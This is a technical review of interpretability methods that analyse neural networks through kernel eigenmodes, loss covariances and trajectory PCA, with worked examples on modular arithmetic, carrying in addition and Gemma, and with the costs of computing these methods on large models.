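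The fairer comparison is 12 of 12 grokking runs against 1 of 6 controls. If the signature were unrelated to grokking, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,400 times. But the six controls cover only two operations, which could differ from the other four in other ways. The gap also depends on the size of the updates. Updates six times smaller would shrink it 36-fold without being any more concentrated, and it fell 40-fold on average in the grokking runs. Dividing the gap by the sum of the eigenvalues would remove this effect.

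### Which inputs respond

For addition, the results from one seed were:

| Direction | Position | Strongest frequency | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Before the edge | 26 | 0.33 |
| v₂ | Before the edge | 26 | 0.16 |
| v₃ | Before the edge | 25 | 0.40 |
| v₄ | After the edge | 8 | 0.18 |
| v₅ | After the edge | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu compares these values with 0.021, the average share of one frequency out of 48, and reports that 0.40 is 19 times higher. But F is the share of the strongest frequency, which averages about 0.09 in pure noise. The values for v₁ and v₃ are still far too high to be noise. The contrast between the two groups is weaker, because v₄ has a higher F than v₂ and because v₅ also peaks at frequency 26.

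Xu describes the three leading directions as collapsing to a single mode at frequency 25 to 26. But over the 97 possible sums, waves of frequency 25 and 26 are orthogonal, so they are as different as waves of frequency 3 and 26. We also don't know whether the network relies on either one. Xu cites the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, but their main network used modulus 113, and key frequencies vary between seeds. A direct test would remove frequency 26 from the outputs of Xu's own network and measure how much performance drops.

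A high F also doesn't mean the wave explains most of the response, because step 4 averages away everything that doesn't depend on the sum. In a separate regression, waves in a + b explained 17 to 29 per cent of the change in the network's internal state along the leading directions.

### How much depends on the chosen basis?

When Xu grouped multiplication problems by their answers, no leading direction had an F above 0.11. The pattern appeared only after a change of basis. Modulo 97, every number except 0 is a power of 5, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 5¹ × 5² = 5³, which is 125, or 28 modulo 97. When Xu grouped the problems by the sum of their exponents, F for v₁ rose from 0.054 to 0.32, and all three leading directions peaked at frequency 29.

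With enough freedom to reorder the groups, anyone could produce a high F. Sorting 97 evenly spread numbers from lowest to highest gives an F of about 0.61, higher than any value in the addition table. The discrete logarithm allows much less freedom, because algebra fixes the order before anyone looks at the network, and using a different base only renumbers the frequencies. Xu also tried the discrete logarithm on the addition network, where it reduced F to 20 to 30 per cent of its original value, close to what noise would give. This is good evidence that the response follows the structure of the task. But someone who didn't know the task was multiplication would probably have concluded that the response had no pattern.

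The other two operations gave less clear results. For subtraction, the leading directions peaked at three different frequencies (16, 6 and 32). Their average F was about 0.16, the same as for the directions after the edge. Xu reports this as a negative result.

For a² + b², Xu tried five bases, and F stayed between about 0.10 and 0.15. One of these bases fits the algebra exactly. Since 22² equals −1 modulo 97, a² + b² factors as (a + 22b)(a − 22b), and discrete logarithms turn this product into a sum. This basis may have failed because the network computes the answer another way, or because the method missed the structure. Nobody has worked out this network's algorithm, so we can't tell which.

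Xu then considered whether the network combines addition and multiplication, because a² + b² equals (a + b)² − 2ab. Adding products of the two kinds of wave to a regression raised R² from 0.04 to 0.16. Xu writes that these products help for a² + b² but not for the simpler operations. In the paper's results, however, they also raised R² by about 0.10 for addition and for multiplication, where the network has nothing to combine, so much of the gain may come from giving the regression more terms to fit.

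A companion paper, *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), applies the analysis to balanced brackets and groups the inputs by nesting depth. F reached 0.87 at the lowest frequency. But with only 13 depth levels, a response that rises linearly with depth already has an F of 0.62, so the high value shows mainly that the response differs between deep and shallow brackets. Directions before and after the edge had the same pattern, so the edge didn't separate meaningful directions from the rest.

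### Negative results for heads, activations and autoencoders

Xu argues that methods that examine a network's parts can't detect these modes, because the leading directions involve many attention heads and change many dimensions of the internal state.

The evidence about heads is uncertain because Xu's comparison may not match the paper's formula. Xu compares the largest share, 0.14, with an even spread over the eight heads, but the formula takes the largest share among 32 blocks, one for each combination of layer, head and type of weight matrix. An even spread over 32 blocks would give each a share of 0.031, so if Xu used the formula as written, the largest share was 4.5 times that. No single head dominates in either case, but the directions may not be spread evenly.

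For the autoencoder test, Xu trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features and listed the 20 features that each leading direction changed most. The overlap between two lists (shared features divided by distinct features on either list) ranged from 0.25 to 0.60. When Xu perturbed the weights along random directions instead, the average overlap was between 0.30 and 0.83, depending on the operation, so the leading directions shared no more features than random directions did. Comparing only with random lists of 20 features, which would have an overlap of about 0.02, would have produced a false positive. The Fourier analysis also needs a comparison with random directions in weight space, since Xu compares F only with uniform power and with directions after the edge.

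These results apply to the update directions, not to the network's algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found the waves of modular addition in a transformer's activations, so methods that examine a network's parts can detect those waves.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. POLCA splits each token's loss change between directions in weight space. They tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems. Each digit has two labels, its position in the answer and whether it needs a carry. In 457 + 268 = 725, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 7 + 8 is 15, and the hundreds digit needs one because 57 + 68 is 125.

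Clustering the plain loss curves largely recovered the digit positions but not the carries. To compare methods, Kangaslahti and colleagues took the cluster with the highest share of digits that need a carry. They excluded clusters where more than a small share of the carries went into the thousands place, because that carry only determines whether the answer starts with 0 or 1.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
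|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss Change Allocation (individual weights) | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with Hessian directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

The paper gives no base rate for carries. If the digits in the problems are uniformly random, 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits need a carry. The plain loss curves' score of 0.514 is therefore little better than chance.

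Reporting the highest share favours a method that produces more clusters, since each cluster is another chance to match the label. The plain loss curves had one clustering, while POLCA had one for each of up to 50 directions. But chance alone can't explain the difference. Each cluster had to contain at least 150 tokens. In a random group of 150 tens and hundreds digits, the share of carries would be about 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the highest share among 100 such groups would be only about 0.57. Loss Change Allocation also had a clustering for each of the 50 largest weights, and reached 0.792. These calculations don't show how many of POLCA's other clusters are meaningful, though. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the labels to find the best cluster, which a researcher studying an unknown skill couldn't do.

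Even random directions gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries, so most of the gain over plain loss curves comes from splitting the loss rather than from the choice of directions. Splitting may help because the projected curves depend on each token's gradient, which contains information that the loss alone doesn't. But the cluster from random directions contained 66 per cent of the carries, compared with 74 per cent for the Hessian directions, not counting tokens that the clustering algorithm set aside as outliers.

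The choice of directions mattered much more for hidden breakthroughs. Flat, noisy curves could meet the definition of a breakthrough, but few clusters along random directions did. This makes the 35.5 per cent figure more credible, although training could also produce larger random jumps along the Hessian directions, where the loss has the highest curvature.

The larger problem is that Kangaslahti and colleagues also developed the method on this task. They chose the clustering settings that performed best on it and chose the Hessian directions after trying several alternatives. A stronger test would apply the same settings to a new task with known skills. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Finally, because the labels describe the problems rather than the network, a cluster of carries shows that these digits have similar projected losses, but nobody checked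 whether the network has a separate mechanism for carrying.

### Addition and division in one network

*The Loss Kernel* tests whether loss covariances can separate two tasks. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, then recorded its losses on 10,000 problems, half from each task, while sampling weights near the trained ones. A UMAP plot of the loss correlations showed two clear clusters, one for each task, and a small third cluster for division problems where the first number is 0. The covariances between the tasks were near zero, which is consistent with the two main clusters.

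The clusters may come from the design of the experiment. To encourage separate mechanisms, the researchers gave each task its own vocabulary, so the 5 in an addition problem and the 5 in a division problem were different tokens with different weights. As a result, only problems from the same task could share tokens. Each addition problem has the same first number, second number or answer as about 150 of the other addition problems in the test. Random noise in the weights for the shared tokens could make the losses on those problems rise and fall together, even in an untrained network.

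In their ImageNet plots, the researchers corrected for a closely related effect between images with the same label. They don't describe a similar correction for the arithmetic network, or a test on an untrained version of it. Shared tokens could also explain the third cluster. Two different problems from the same task can normally share only one of their three numbers, because any two of the numbers determine the third. Division problems that start with 0 are the exception, since they all share the first number and the answer.

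The researchers also report that a single axis separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. This axis came from the average rise in each problem's loss when the weights moved, not from the covariances between problems. The score could be high just because the network's predictions are more fragile on one task than on the other, so it doesn't test the kernel.

We also don't know what the network had learned, or whether the two tasks used different mechanisms. Training continued until the network answered every training problem correctly, which it could have done by memorising them. The experiment therefore shows that the kernel can recover which task a problem belongs to when the tasks share no tokens, but it doesn't test whether the kernel can recover a known algorithm.

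### What would a fair test need?

An untrained network is the simplest control for all these methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised networks, count the number m that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + m) / (1 + B)

With 19 randomised networks, the lowest possible p is 0.05. The kind of randomisation determines what the test can rule out. Networks with fresh random weights control for the architecture and the data, and networks trained on shuffled answers would also control for patterns that any training produces. Methods that choose directions in weight space would also need a comparison with random directions in the trained network.

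The tasks should also share some of the same computation, so that a method can't succeed just by detecting different inputs. For example, researchers could train one network on addition and subtraction, using the same number tokens and a symbol for the operation. Both tasks can use waves of each input number and then combine them differently. Researchers would first remove individual frequencies to find which ones each task uses. They could then check whether the modes group the two tasks together where they share a frequency and separate them where they don't.

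Xu comes closest to this with a network that learned addition, multiplication and a² + b² using shared layers. For a² + b², the share of power at frequency 26 was 0.20, compared with 0.09 in a network trained on that task alone. Xu interprets this as reuse of the addition mode. However, Xu identified 26 as the addition frequency in a separate network, so we would need to know whether addition also uses it in the shared one. Xu suggests training a² + b² with only addition or only multiplication, which would show whether its frequency depends on the other task.

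More complex tasks may not have a known answer to recover. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examines networks trained on polynomials modulo a prime. The networks' internal representations often combined the waves found in simpler operations, but no clear pattern appeared for difficult polynomials that can't be factorised.

Researchers should also fix the basis, the clustering settings and the score before they look at the test networks. They could make these choices on networks trained with some of the random seeds and test them on the rest. If the method requires a basis taken from the known answer, the result can confirm a hypothesis about the network, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a network nobody understands.

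A method that passes such a test may still fail on language models. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* describes a technique, inspired by the shape of the loss landscape, for finding features that matter to a network's computation and interact with few others. It worked on a modular addition transformer and a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the researchers found no interpretable features with it in two small language models.

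## How do the chosen inputs and outputs shape the modes?

Researchers can compute modes on every possible input for modular addition. They can't do this for a language model, so they have to choose a sample of text. They also have to choose which numbers to record for each input and how to rescale them. Each choice can change the modes even though the network stays the same.

### Counting an input twice

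On the inputs A and B, the two-weight network has a shared mode with eigenvalue 2 and a difference mode with eigenvalue 0.5. Suppose the probe set contains A twice. The kernel gets an extra row and column:

K = [[1.25, 1.25, 0.75], [1.25, 1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 0.75, 1.25]]

One eigenvalue is now 0, because no weight change can give the two copies of A different outputs. The copies have equal values in the other two modes, so we can still describe each mode by its ratio of A to B.

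| Copies of A | Eigenvalues | Leading mode, A to B | Second mode, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.11 and 0.64 | 1.24 to 1 | −0.40 to 1 |
| 10 | 12.98 and 0.77 | 1.56 to 1 | −0.06 to 1 |

As the number of copies grows, the leading mode approaches a ratio of 1.67 to 1, which is the ratio of A's kernel entries (1.25 and 0.75). The mode therefore approaches the pattern of changes that a training step on A alone would cause.

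In general, a mode ψ of the kernel satisfies

Σ p(x′) K(x, x′) ψ(x′) = μ ψ(x)

where the sum runs over the distinct inputs x′, p(x′) is the share of the probe set that x′ makes up, and μ is the eigenvalue divided by the size of the probe set. The equation contains p, so a mode belongs to a network together with a distribution of inputs. The same is true of trajectory PCA and the loss kernel, because an input that appears twice adds its variance twice.

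### Rare and missing skills

Suppose n passages in a probe set need the same skill. Each has a kernel entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the others in the group, and 0 with passages outside it. The group's largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.5(n − 1), which is 5.5 for 10 passages and 250.5 for 500. A short list of leading modes can therefore leave out a skill that few probe passages need, even if the network performs it perfectly.

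Lin reduced this problem by balancing the parts of speech, but which extra labels were included, such as past tense, still depended on chance. The infinitive label had the closest match of all the labels in the original probe set, but Lin left it out of one of three redrawn sets because it had fewer than the minimum of 30 examples.

Gordon and colleagues also balanced their sample across subsets of the Pile, which helps reveal patterns specific to code or mathematics. A probe set of children's stories would probably not have revealed that the model treats asterisks for multiplication differently from asterisks for italics. However, because of the balancing, the size of a cluster reflects how common the pattern is in the balanced sample rather than in the Pile.

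If a skill is missing from the probe set, extending the modes to new inputs can't recover it. With only A in the probe set, the two-weight network has one mode, and Lin's formula for scoring new inputs gives B 0.6 times the value of A. But no mode computed from A alone can describe a weight change of length 1 in the direction (1, −3)/√10, which leaves the output on A unchanged and changes the output on B by 0.89.

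Trajectory PCA has the same limitation. Ridge and dMMSE give similar predictions late in a sequence, so if Carroll and colleagues had recorded only the last few predictions, the turn from ridge to dMMSE might have been hard to see. The choice of predictions also affects the smaller components. The third depended most on the first two predictions in a sequence, and the fourth on later ones.

Every probe sequence used the same task, so their check with fewer sequences tested the effect of sample size but not of input distribution. They suggest using the method on other distributions, but their PCA uses only this one. Mao and colleagues compared training and test images, and three dimensions captured less of the explained stress on the test images.

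### New samples and close eigenvalues

Two samples from the same distribution can also give different modes. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues that differ by g, and a new sample adds a term e that links them but changes nothing else. Both eigenvectors then rotate by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e / g

If e is 0.1 and g is 1.5, the rotation is about 4 degrees. If g is 0.05, it is 38 degrees, and each new eigenvector is close to an equal mixture of the old ones. The plane that contains both eigenvectors doesn't change, which is another reason to compare subspaces instead of single eigenvectors.

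We can compare eigenvectors from two samples by mapping each eigenvector ψ to its direction in weight space, Jᵀψ. We can't compare the eigenvectors directly because their entries correspond to different passages. In the two-weight network, counting A twice rotates the leading direction by 12 degrees. We can also score both sets of modes on a third set of inputs.

The results for Gemma-3-270M varied when Lin redrew the probe sets. Across the four draws, the best eigenvector's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 for third person and from 0.76 to 0.83 for determiners. Both ranges are wider than the kernel's average advantage over PCA in the original draw (0.034). The best eigenvector for verbs came from layers 15, 12, 16 and 14 in the four draws. Several layers may have nearly equal scores, so the change in layer doesn't prove that the modes changed much. Lin compared only the scores, so we don't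 know whether the same directions in weight space matched the labels each time.

### One output, all outputs or their sum

A classifier or language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class or word, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The flattened kernel uses all the logits, so it can give too much weight to changes that don't affect the probabilities, such as adding the same number to every logit. In Gemma, this shift would alter 262,144 logits at once, so it could produce a large eigenvalue. Subtracting each input's average logit before computing the gradients removes the shift.

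A method that needs less compute adds up all the logits and computes one gradient of the sum. It can work if the gradients of different logits have similar patterns across inputs, but the sum misses some changes in the prediction. For example, the sum stays the same when one logit rises by 1 and another falls by 1, even though the prediction changes. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that this approximation becomes accurate in wide networks with random weights. Training could make it less accurate.

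Engel and colleagues tested how well different kernels describe trained networks. For each kernel, they fitted a linear model that predicts an input's class from the kernel's values between that input and the training examples. They compared the model's confidence in the correct class with the network's, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

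The trace kernel is the sum of the separate kernels for each class. The normalised version also divides each entry by the sizes of the two inputs' gradients, so that each input's entry with itself is 1. The projected versions compress each gradient to 10,240 random combinations of its components. The last two columns are for one image classifier with a backdoor, tested with and without its trigger, a yellow square.

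| Kernel | ResNet-18, images | BERT, sentences | Backdoor, clean images | Backdoor, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, normalised | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.569 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| Trace, normalised and projected | 0.737 | 0.800 | 0.565 | 0.418 |
| Summed logits, normalised and projected | 0.407 | 0.72 | 0.554 | 0.665 |

The summed-logit kernel did much worse than the others on ResNet-18. Projection probably isn't the main reason, since it lowered the trace kernel's score by only 0.04. On backdoor-triggered images with the same network, however, the summed-logit kernel did best, so the best choice of output can depend on the probe set.

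For ResNet-18 and BERT, the linear models' test accuracy was within about 0.6 percentage points of the network's for all four kernels, so accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences. But these scores measure each kernel as a whole and don't show which kernel has the most meaningful eigenvectors.

### Logits, probabilities and losses

Even for a single output, the modes depend on whether it is measured as a logit difference, a probability or a loss. In a network with two classes, let z be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. If p is the probability of the correct class, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much and log p by (1 − p) times as much. The loss is −log p, so it changes by the same amount as log p in the opposite direction.

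| Probability of the correct class | Change in logit difference | Change in probability | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The last three columns are rates of change with respect to the logit difference. Probabilities emphasise inputs on which the network is uncertain, while log-probabilities and losses emphasise inputs it gets wrong. Each kernel entry is scaled by the product of these rates for its two inputs. In a kernel of loss gradients, if two inputs have logit gradients of the same size, the diagonal entry for an input with p = 0.99 is about 10,000 times smaller than for one with p = 0.01.

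For squared error, the gradient of the loss on input i is rᵢ times the gradient of the output, where rᵢ is the error. The kernel of loss gradients is therefore

Kᵢⱼ(loss) = rᵢ rⱼ Kᵢⱼ

Inputs that the network predicts perfectly have entries of zero and disappear from the modes. The modes also change during training, even when the output kernel is constant, as in the two-weight network.

| Time t | Error on A | Error on B | Leading loss mode (A, B) |
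|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.41 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | −0.52 | 0.33 | (1, −0.49) |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.10 | (1, −1) |
| End of training | 0 | 0 | None |

At t = 4, the leading loss mode and the leading output mode correspond to the same weight change, but the loss mode has opposite signs on A and B, while the output mode has the same sign on both. Raising both weights equally raises both outputs, which lowers the loss on A, where the output is too low, and raises the loss on B, where it is too high.

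Michaud and colleagues kept examples from disappearing by scaling each token's loss gradient to length 1. This was important because they had chosen tokens with low losses. Scaling keeps the sign of the error but can magnify numerical noise when the gradient is almost zero. The loss kernel from SGLD sampling doesn't disappear in the same way, because it also reflects the curvature of the loss.

Computing a loss also requires a label. Engel and colleagues use output gradients partly because they want to explain predictions on unlabelled inputs. In ordinary text, the next token serves as the label, but for an unlabelled image, researchers must choose a label, such as the network's own prediction, before they can compute a loss.

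### Distances between probability distributions

Suppose the probability of one word rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of another rises from 0.5 to 0.509. Both rise by 0.009, so PCA on plain probabilities treats them alike. In log-probabilities, the first change is about 129 times larger than the second. Taking square roots of the probabilities is a compromise that makes the first change about 11 times larger.

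The Hellinger distance H between two distributions p and q uses these square roots:

H² = ½ Σ_c (√p_c − √q_c)²

For similar distributions, H² is about a quarter of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. (Liu and colleagues give the factor as one half, which doesn't fit their definition of H.) H² is half the ordinary squared distance between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. Running PCA on these square roots therefore gives the same plot as InPCA with Hellinger distances, up to scale. It also provides loadings, which InPCA on a table of distances doesn't.

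Mao and colleagues used the closely related Bhattacharyya distance. For a single input, it equals −log(1 − H²), which is close to H² when the predictions are similar. But it can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so InPCA can produce negative eigenvalues.

Liu and colleagues plotted LLaMA-2's predictions for growing prompts with several of these distances. In two dimensions, the Hellinger plot preserved 91 per cent of the distances and showed a smooth path. PCA on plain probabilities preserved 83 per cent of its own distances, and the path jumped erratically. With a symmetric version of the KL divergence, the path appeared to end far from the true distribution because the two-dimensional plot left out a third dimension with a negative eigenvalue, which cancelled most of that distance.

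### Centring and rescaling

Centring a kernel, which means subtracting its average over the inputs, can remove the leading mode. In the two-weight network, centring removes the shared mode, which has the same value on A and B, and leaves only the difference mode, with eigenvalue 0.5. In the digit network that Jacot and colleagues studied, the first eigenvector was almost constant, so centring would remove most of it too. Lin didn't centre the kernels, and found that the leading group in the main modular addition transformer had five eigenvectors for four Fourier features. Lin suggests that the extra eigenvector comes from a constant pattern.

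A table of losses across checkpoints can be centred by row, by column, or both. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) does both, using a table in which each row holds one model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of texts. It subtracts each row's average, then each column's average. The squared distance between two rows, divided by the number of texts, is then the variance across the texts of the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. For similar models and suitable texts, half this variance approximates the KL divergence between the models.

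*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applies this approach to Pythia checkpoints from five model sizes and seven random seeds. The divergence between successive checkpoints was much larger during warm-up than later in training. After step 10,000, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed by a similar amount at every model size.

Subtracting each row's average loses overall progress, so a checkpoint that improves equally on every text doesn't move. Without the subtraction, overall progress would probably dominate the first component. Averaging over texts can hide opposite changes because they cancel, as in any average loss curve. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models with a Target Model* (2026) uses a value for each text to analyse training, but an average for each domain, such as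 code, to choose training data.

Dividing by the variance, or by the size of the gradient, stops a few inputs from dominating. This normalization improved the trace kernel in all four of Engel and colleagues' comparisons, but it can also discard useful information. In *The Loss Kernel*, the variance of each image's loss identified mislabelled images, and converting covariances to correlations would have removed that variance.

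Gordon and colleagues went further by subtracting each token's average across the parts of Pythia-14M. They describe this as equivalent to removing the first principal component, but that is exactly true only if the component has equal loadings on every part. If it explained 95 per cent of the variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a vector of equal loadings, subtracting the average would leave about 4 per cent of its variance, or 3.8 per cent of the original total. All the other components together would account for only 5 per cent, so what remained of the first could still strongly affect the clusters.

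### Layers with large gradients

The kernel also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we replace w₁ in the two-weight network with 2u₁ and treat u₁ as the weight, the network can still compute the same outputs, but the derivative with respect to u₁ is twice the derivative with respect to w₁. The first weight's contribution to the kernel therefore becomes four times as large, and the leading mode's ratio of A to B changes from 1 to about 2.08.

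Two ReLU networks with identical outputs on every input can have different kernel modes. A ReLU neuron outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If we double all the weights into a neuron, including any bias, and halve the weights out of it, the network's outputs stay the same. But the gradients for the incoming weights halve and those for the outgoing weights double, which can change the kernel modes. Trajectory PCA components and per-example loss curves don't use the weights, so they would be the same for both networks if the networks' outputs matched at every checkpoint. The localized posterior does depend on how the weights are scaled, because it penalises distance from the checkpoint.

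Researchers could divide each layer's kernel by the sum of its diagonal entries before adding the kernels, so that the layer with the largest gradients doesn't determine the leading modes. If we treat the two weights in the example as separate layers, this cancels the change of units and brings the ratio back to 1. But it also gives every layer equal influence, which is the researcher's choice. Lin's layerwise kernels avoid this choice but can't be used to find modes that require coordinated changes in several layers. Lin suggests studying several layers together in future work.

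### Checks to report with a mode

Researchers can make a mode easier to interpret and reproduce by reporting:

- where the probe inputs came from, how many there were, and what share belonged to each known type;
- how much the subspace changed with a new sample from the same source, and with a sample from a different one;
- the eigenvalues just before and after the point where they cut off the list of modes;
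- the exact output they used, and whether the mode also appeared with another reasonable choice;
- any centring, rescaling or removal of components, and how much variance it removed;
- for kernel methods, each layer's share of the sum of the eigenvalues.

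## What does each method cost on a large network?

Researchers check a mode by recomputing it on new samples, with other outputs, and in untrained networks. On a large network, the compute a method needs determines whether they can use it at all and how many of these checks they can run.

### Why the Jacobian is too large to store

The Jacobian has a row for every pair of input and output and a column for every weight. In Lin's example of 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, it has 10¹³ entries, which take up 40,000 GB at four bytes each. The kernel for the same example has 100,000 rows and columns and takes up only 40 GB, so the difficulty is in computing it from the network. When the outputs are a whole vocabulary, even the kernel is too large. For 1,024 passages and Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, it would take up 288 million GB.

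*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares ways to compute the exact kernel. Its formulas ignore constant factors and use N for the number of inputs, O for the number of outputs, P for the number of weights and FP for the time to run the network on one input (one forward pass).

- **Jacobian contraction** computes the gradient of every output and takes all the dot products. This needs time NO·FP + N²O²P. The kernel is a sum over layers, so a program can add one layer's contribution at a time and never hold the whole Jacobian.
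- **Kernel-vector products** multiply the kernel by a list that has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, which gives one column. Each column takes time N·FP and there are NO columns, so the total is N²O·FP.

In a fully connected network, a forward pass uses each weight once, so FP is about P. For Lin's example, contraction then takes about 10¹⁸ operations and kernel-vector products take 10¹⁶. But a transformer that reads 64 tokens uses most of its weights 64 times, which makes FP about 64P and reduces the advantage of kernel-vector products from a factor of 100 to less than 2. Novak and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have the same problem, because they reuse their weights at many positions in an image.

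Their third method, structured derivatives, skips redundant numbers. If a layer multiplies 640 activations by a 640-by-640 weight matrix, the derivatives of its outputs with respect to its weights fill a table of 262 million entries. Every entry is either zero or one of the 640 activations, so the method stores only the activations and finds the order for the remaining multiplications that takes the least computation. With these methods, Novak and colleagues could handle a convolutional network with at least 256 times as many weights as the one in an earlier study that used the same hardware.

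These methods still produce the whole kernel, and finding all its eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of its number of rows. Golikov and colleagues consider direct calculation feasible for up to about 10,000 inputs when the network has one output.

### Lanczos iteration

A researcher who wants only the leading eigenvectors doesn't need to compute the whole kernel. Lanczos iteration (1950) finds them using the kernel's products with a series of vectors.

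1. Choose a random list of length 1, with one value for each row of the kernel.
2. Multiply the kernel by the latest list.
3. Subtract the result's components along all the lists so far, and scale what remains to length 1. This is the next list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m lists, q₁ to q_m.
5. Put the dot products qᵢ · Kqⱼ into an m-by-m matrix and compute its eigenvectors. Each one gives the amounts of q₁ to q_m that add up to an approximate eigenvector of K.

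The product in step 2 can be computed without building the kernel or the Jacobian, because Kv = J(Jᵀv). Jᵀv is the gradient of a single number, the sum of all the outputs weighted by v, so the backward differentiation used in training computes it in one pass over the inputs. This gradient is a direction in weight space. Multiplying it by J gives the rate at which each output changes as the weights move in that direction, which forward differentiation computes in another pass. Lin adds up the results over small batches so that the calculation fits in a GPU's memory.

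The two-weight network shows why repeated multiplication works. The list (1, 0) contains equal amounts of the shared mode and the difference mode. Each multiplication by K doubles the shared mode and halves the difference mode, so the list becomes (1.25, 0.75), then (2.13, 1.88), then (4.06, 3.94), which is almost purely the shared mode. Lanczos iteration extracts more information from the same products by combining all the lists instead of keeping only the last.

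Lin uses 2k products to find k eigenvectors. The 25 eigenvectors for each layer of Gemma-3-270M therefore took 50 products, and all 18 layers took 900. Each list has 655,360 entries in Lin's method, so storing 50 of them takes only about 131 MB.

Computing twice as many products as eigenvectors is a rule of thumb. The method finds well-separated leading eigenvalues first, so the last few of the 25 eigenvectors may be inaccurate. Researchers can check each one with one extra product, by measuring how far Kψ is from λψ. The method can also miss eigenvectors when an eigenvalue is repeated. For example, if a cosine and a sine have exactly the same eigenvalue, a calculation that starts from one list finds only one mixture of them, apart from the effects of rounding. Lin avoided this by using a standard solver on the modular addition networks, which were small enough for one. On a large model,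 starting from several lists at once would avoid it.

### Replacing the vocabulary with the hidden state

Lin used the final hidden state to cut the kernel for Gemma's word scores from 268 million rows to 655,360. The reduction is exact because the model computes every score from the 640 numbers in that state.

Let r(x) be the final hidden state for passage x, a vector of 640 numbers. The last matrix, U, is called the unembedding matrix and has 262,144 rows and 640 columns. It turns r(x) into the word scores f(x) = U r(x).

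1. A small weight change that alters the hidden state by Δr alters the scores by UΔr. For two passages, the block of the output kernel is therefore K_out(x, x′) = U K_r(x, x′) Uᵀ, where K_r is the kernel computed from gradients of the hidden state.
2. Let G = UᵀU, a 640-by-640 matrix. If the hidden state changes by Δr, the squared length of the change in scores is ΔrᵀGΔr.
3. Rescale the hidden-state kernel with the square root of G, to get K̃(x, x′) = G^½ K_r(x, x′) G^½.
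4. Find an eigenvector q of K̃ with eigenvalue λ. It has 640 numbers, q(x), for each passage.
5. Convert it to word scores with y(x) = U G^(−½) q(x).

To check that y is an eigenvector of the output kernel, multiply it by K_out:

Σ U K_r(x, x′) Uᵀ U G^(−½) q(x′) = U Σ K_r(x, x′) G^½ q(x′) = U G^(−½) λ q(x) = λ y(x)

where the sums run over x′. The eigenvalue is the same, and y has the same length as q. Without the rescaling in step 3, the leading eigenvectors would be the patterns that change the hidden state most, even if those changes hardly affected the scores.

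For example, if a hidden state is one number, r, and the three words in the vocabulary have scores r, 2r and 2r, then G is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. If the hidden-state kernel for one passage is 0.5, the rescaled kernel is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, a single number that replaces a three-by-three matrix. The output eigenvector is (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

The reduction covers only weights that affect the scores through the hidden state. Changing the weights in U adds another term to the kernel, equal to the dot product of the two passages' hidden states for each word. Lin avoided this term by using one MLP matrix per layer.

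### Combining the outputs

Other methods save time by computing a different kernel. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2022) studies the summed-logit kernel. For each input, this kernel uses one gradient, that of the sum of all the logits divided by √O. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this reduces the kernel from over 1.8 terabytes to about 18 gigabytes.

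Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland proved that in fully connected networks with random weights, the relative error of the approximate kernel shrinks in proportion to 1/√n or faster, where n is the width. The errors in its largest eigenvalue and in its kernel regression predictions shrink at least that fast too. In trained networks, the entries and largest eigenvalues of the two kernels moved apart during training, but their predictions converged and were almost identical after 50 epochs. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland have no explanation for this. An approximate kernel can therefore predict well without having the right eigenvalues, so good predictions are weak evidence that it has the right modes.

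The summed-logit modes of a classifier may also be misleading, because the sum changes only when the average logit shifts, and shifting every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities. The kernel can still measure whether two inputs rely on similar weights, since all the logits come from the same hidden state, but its eigenvectors don't show how the model's probabilities would change.

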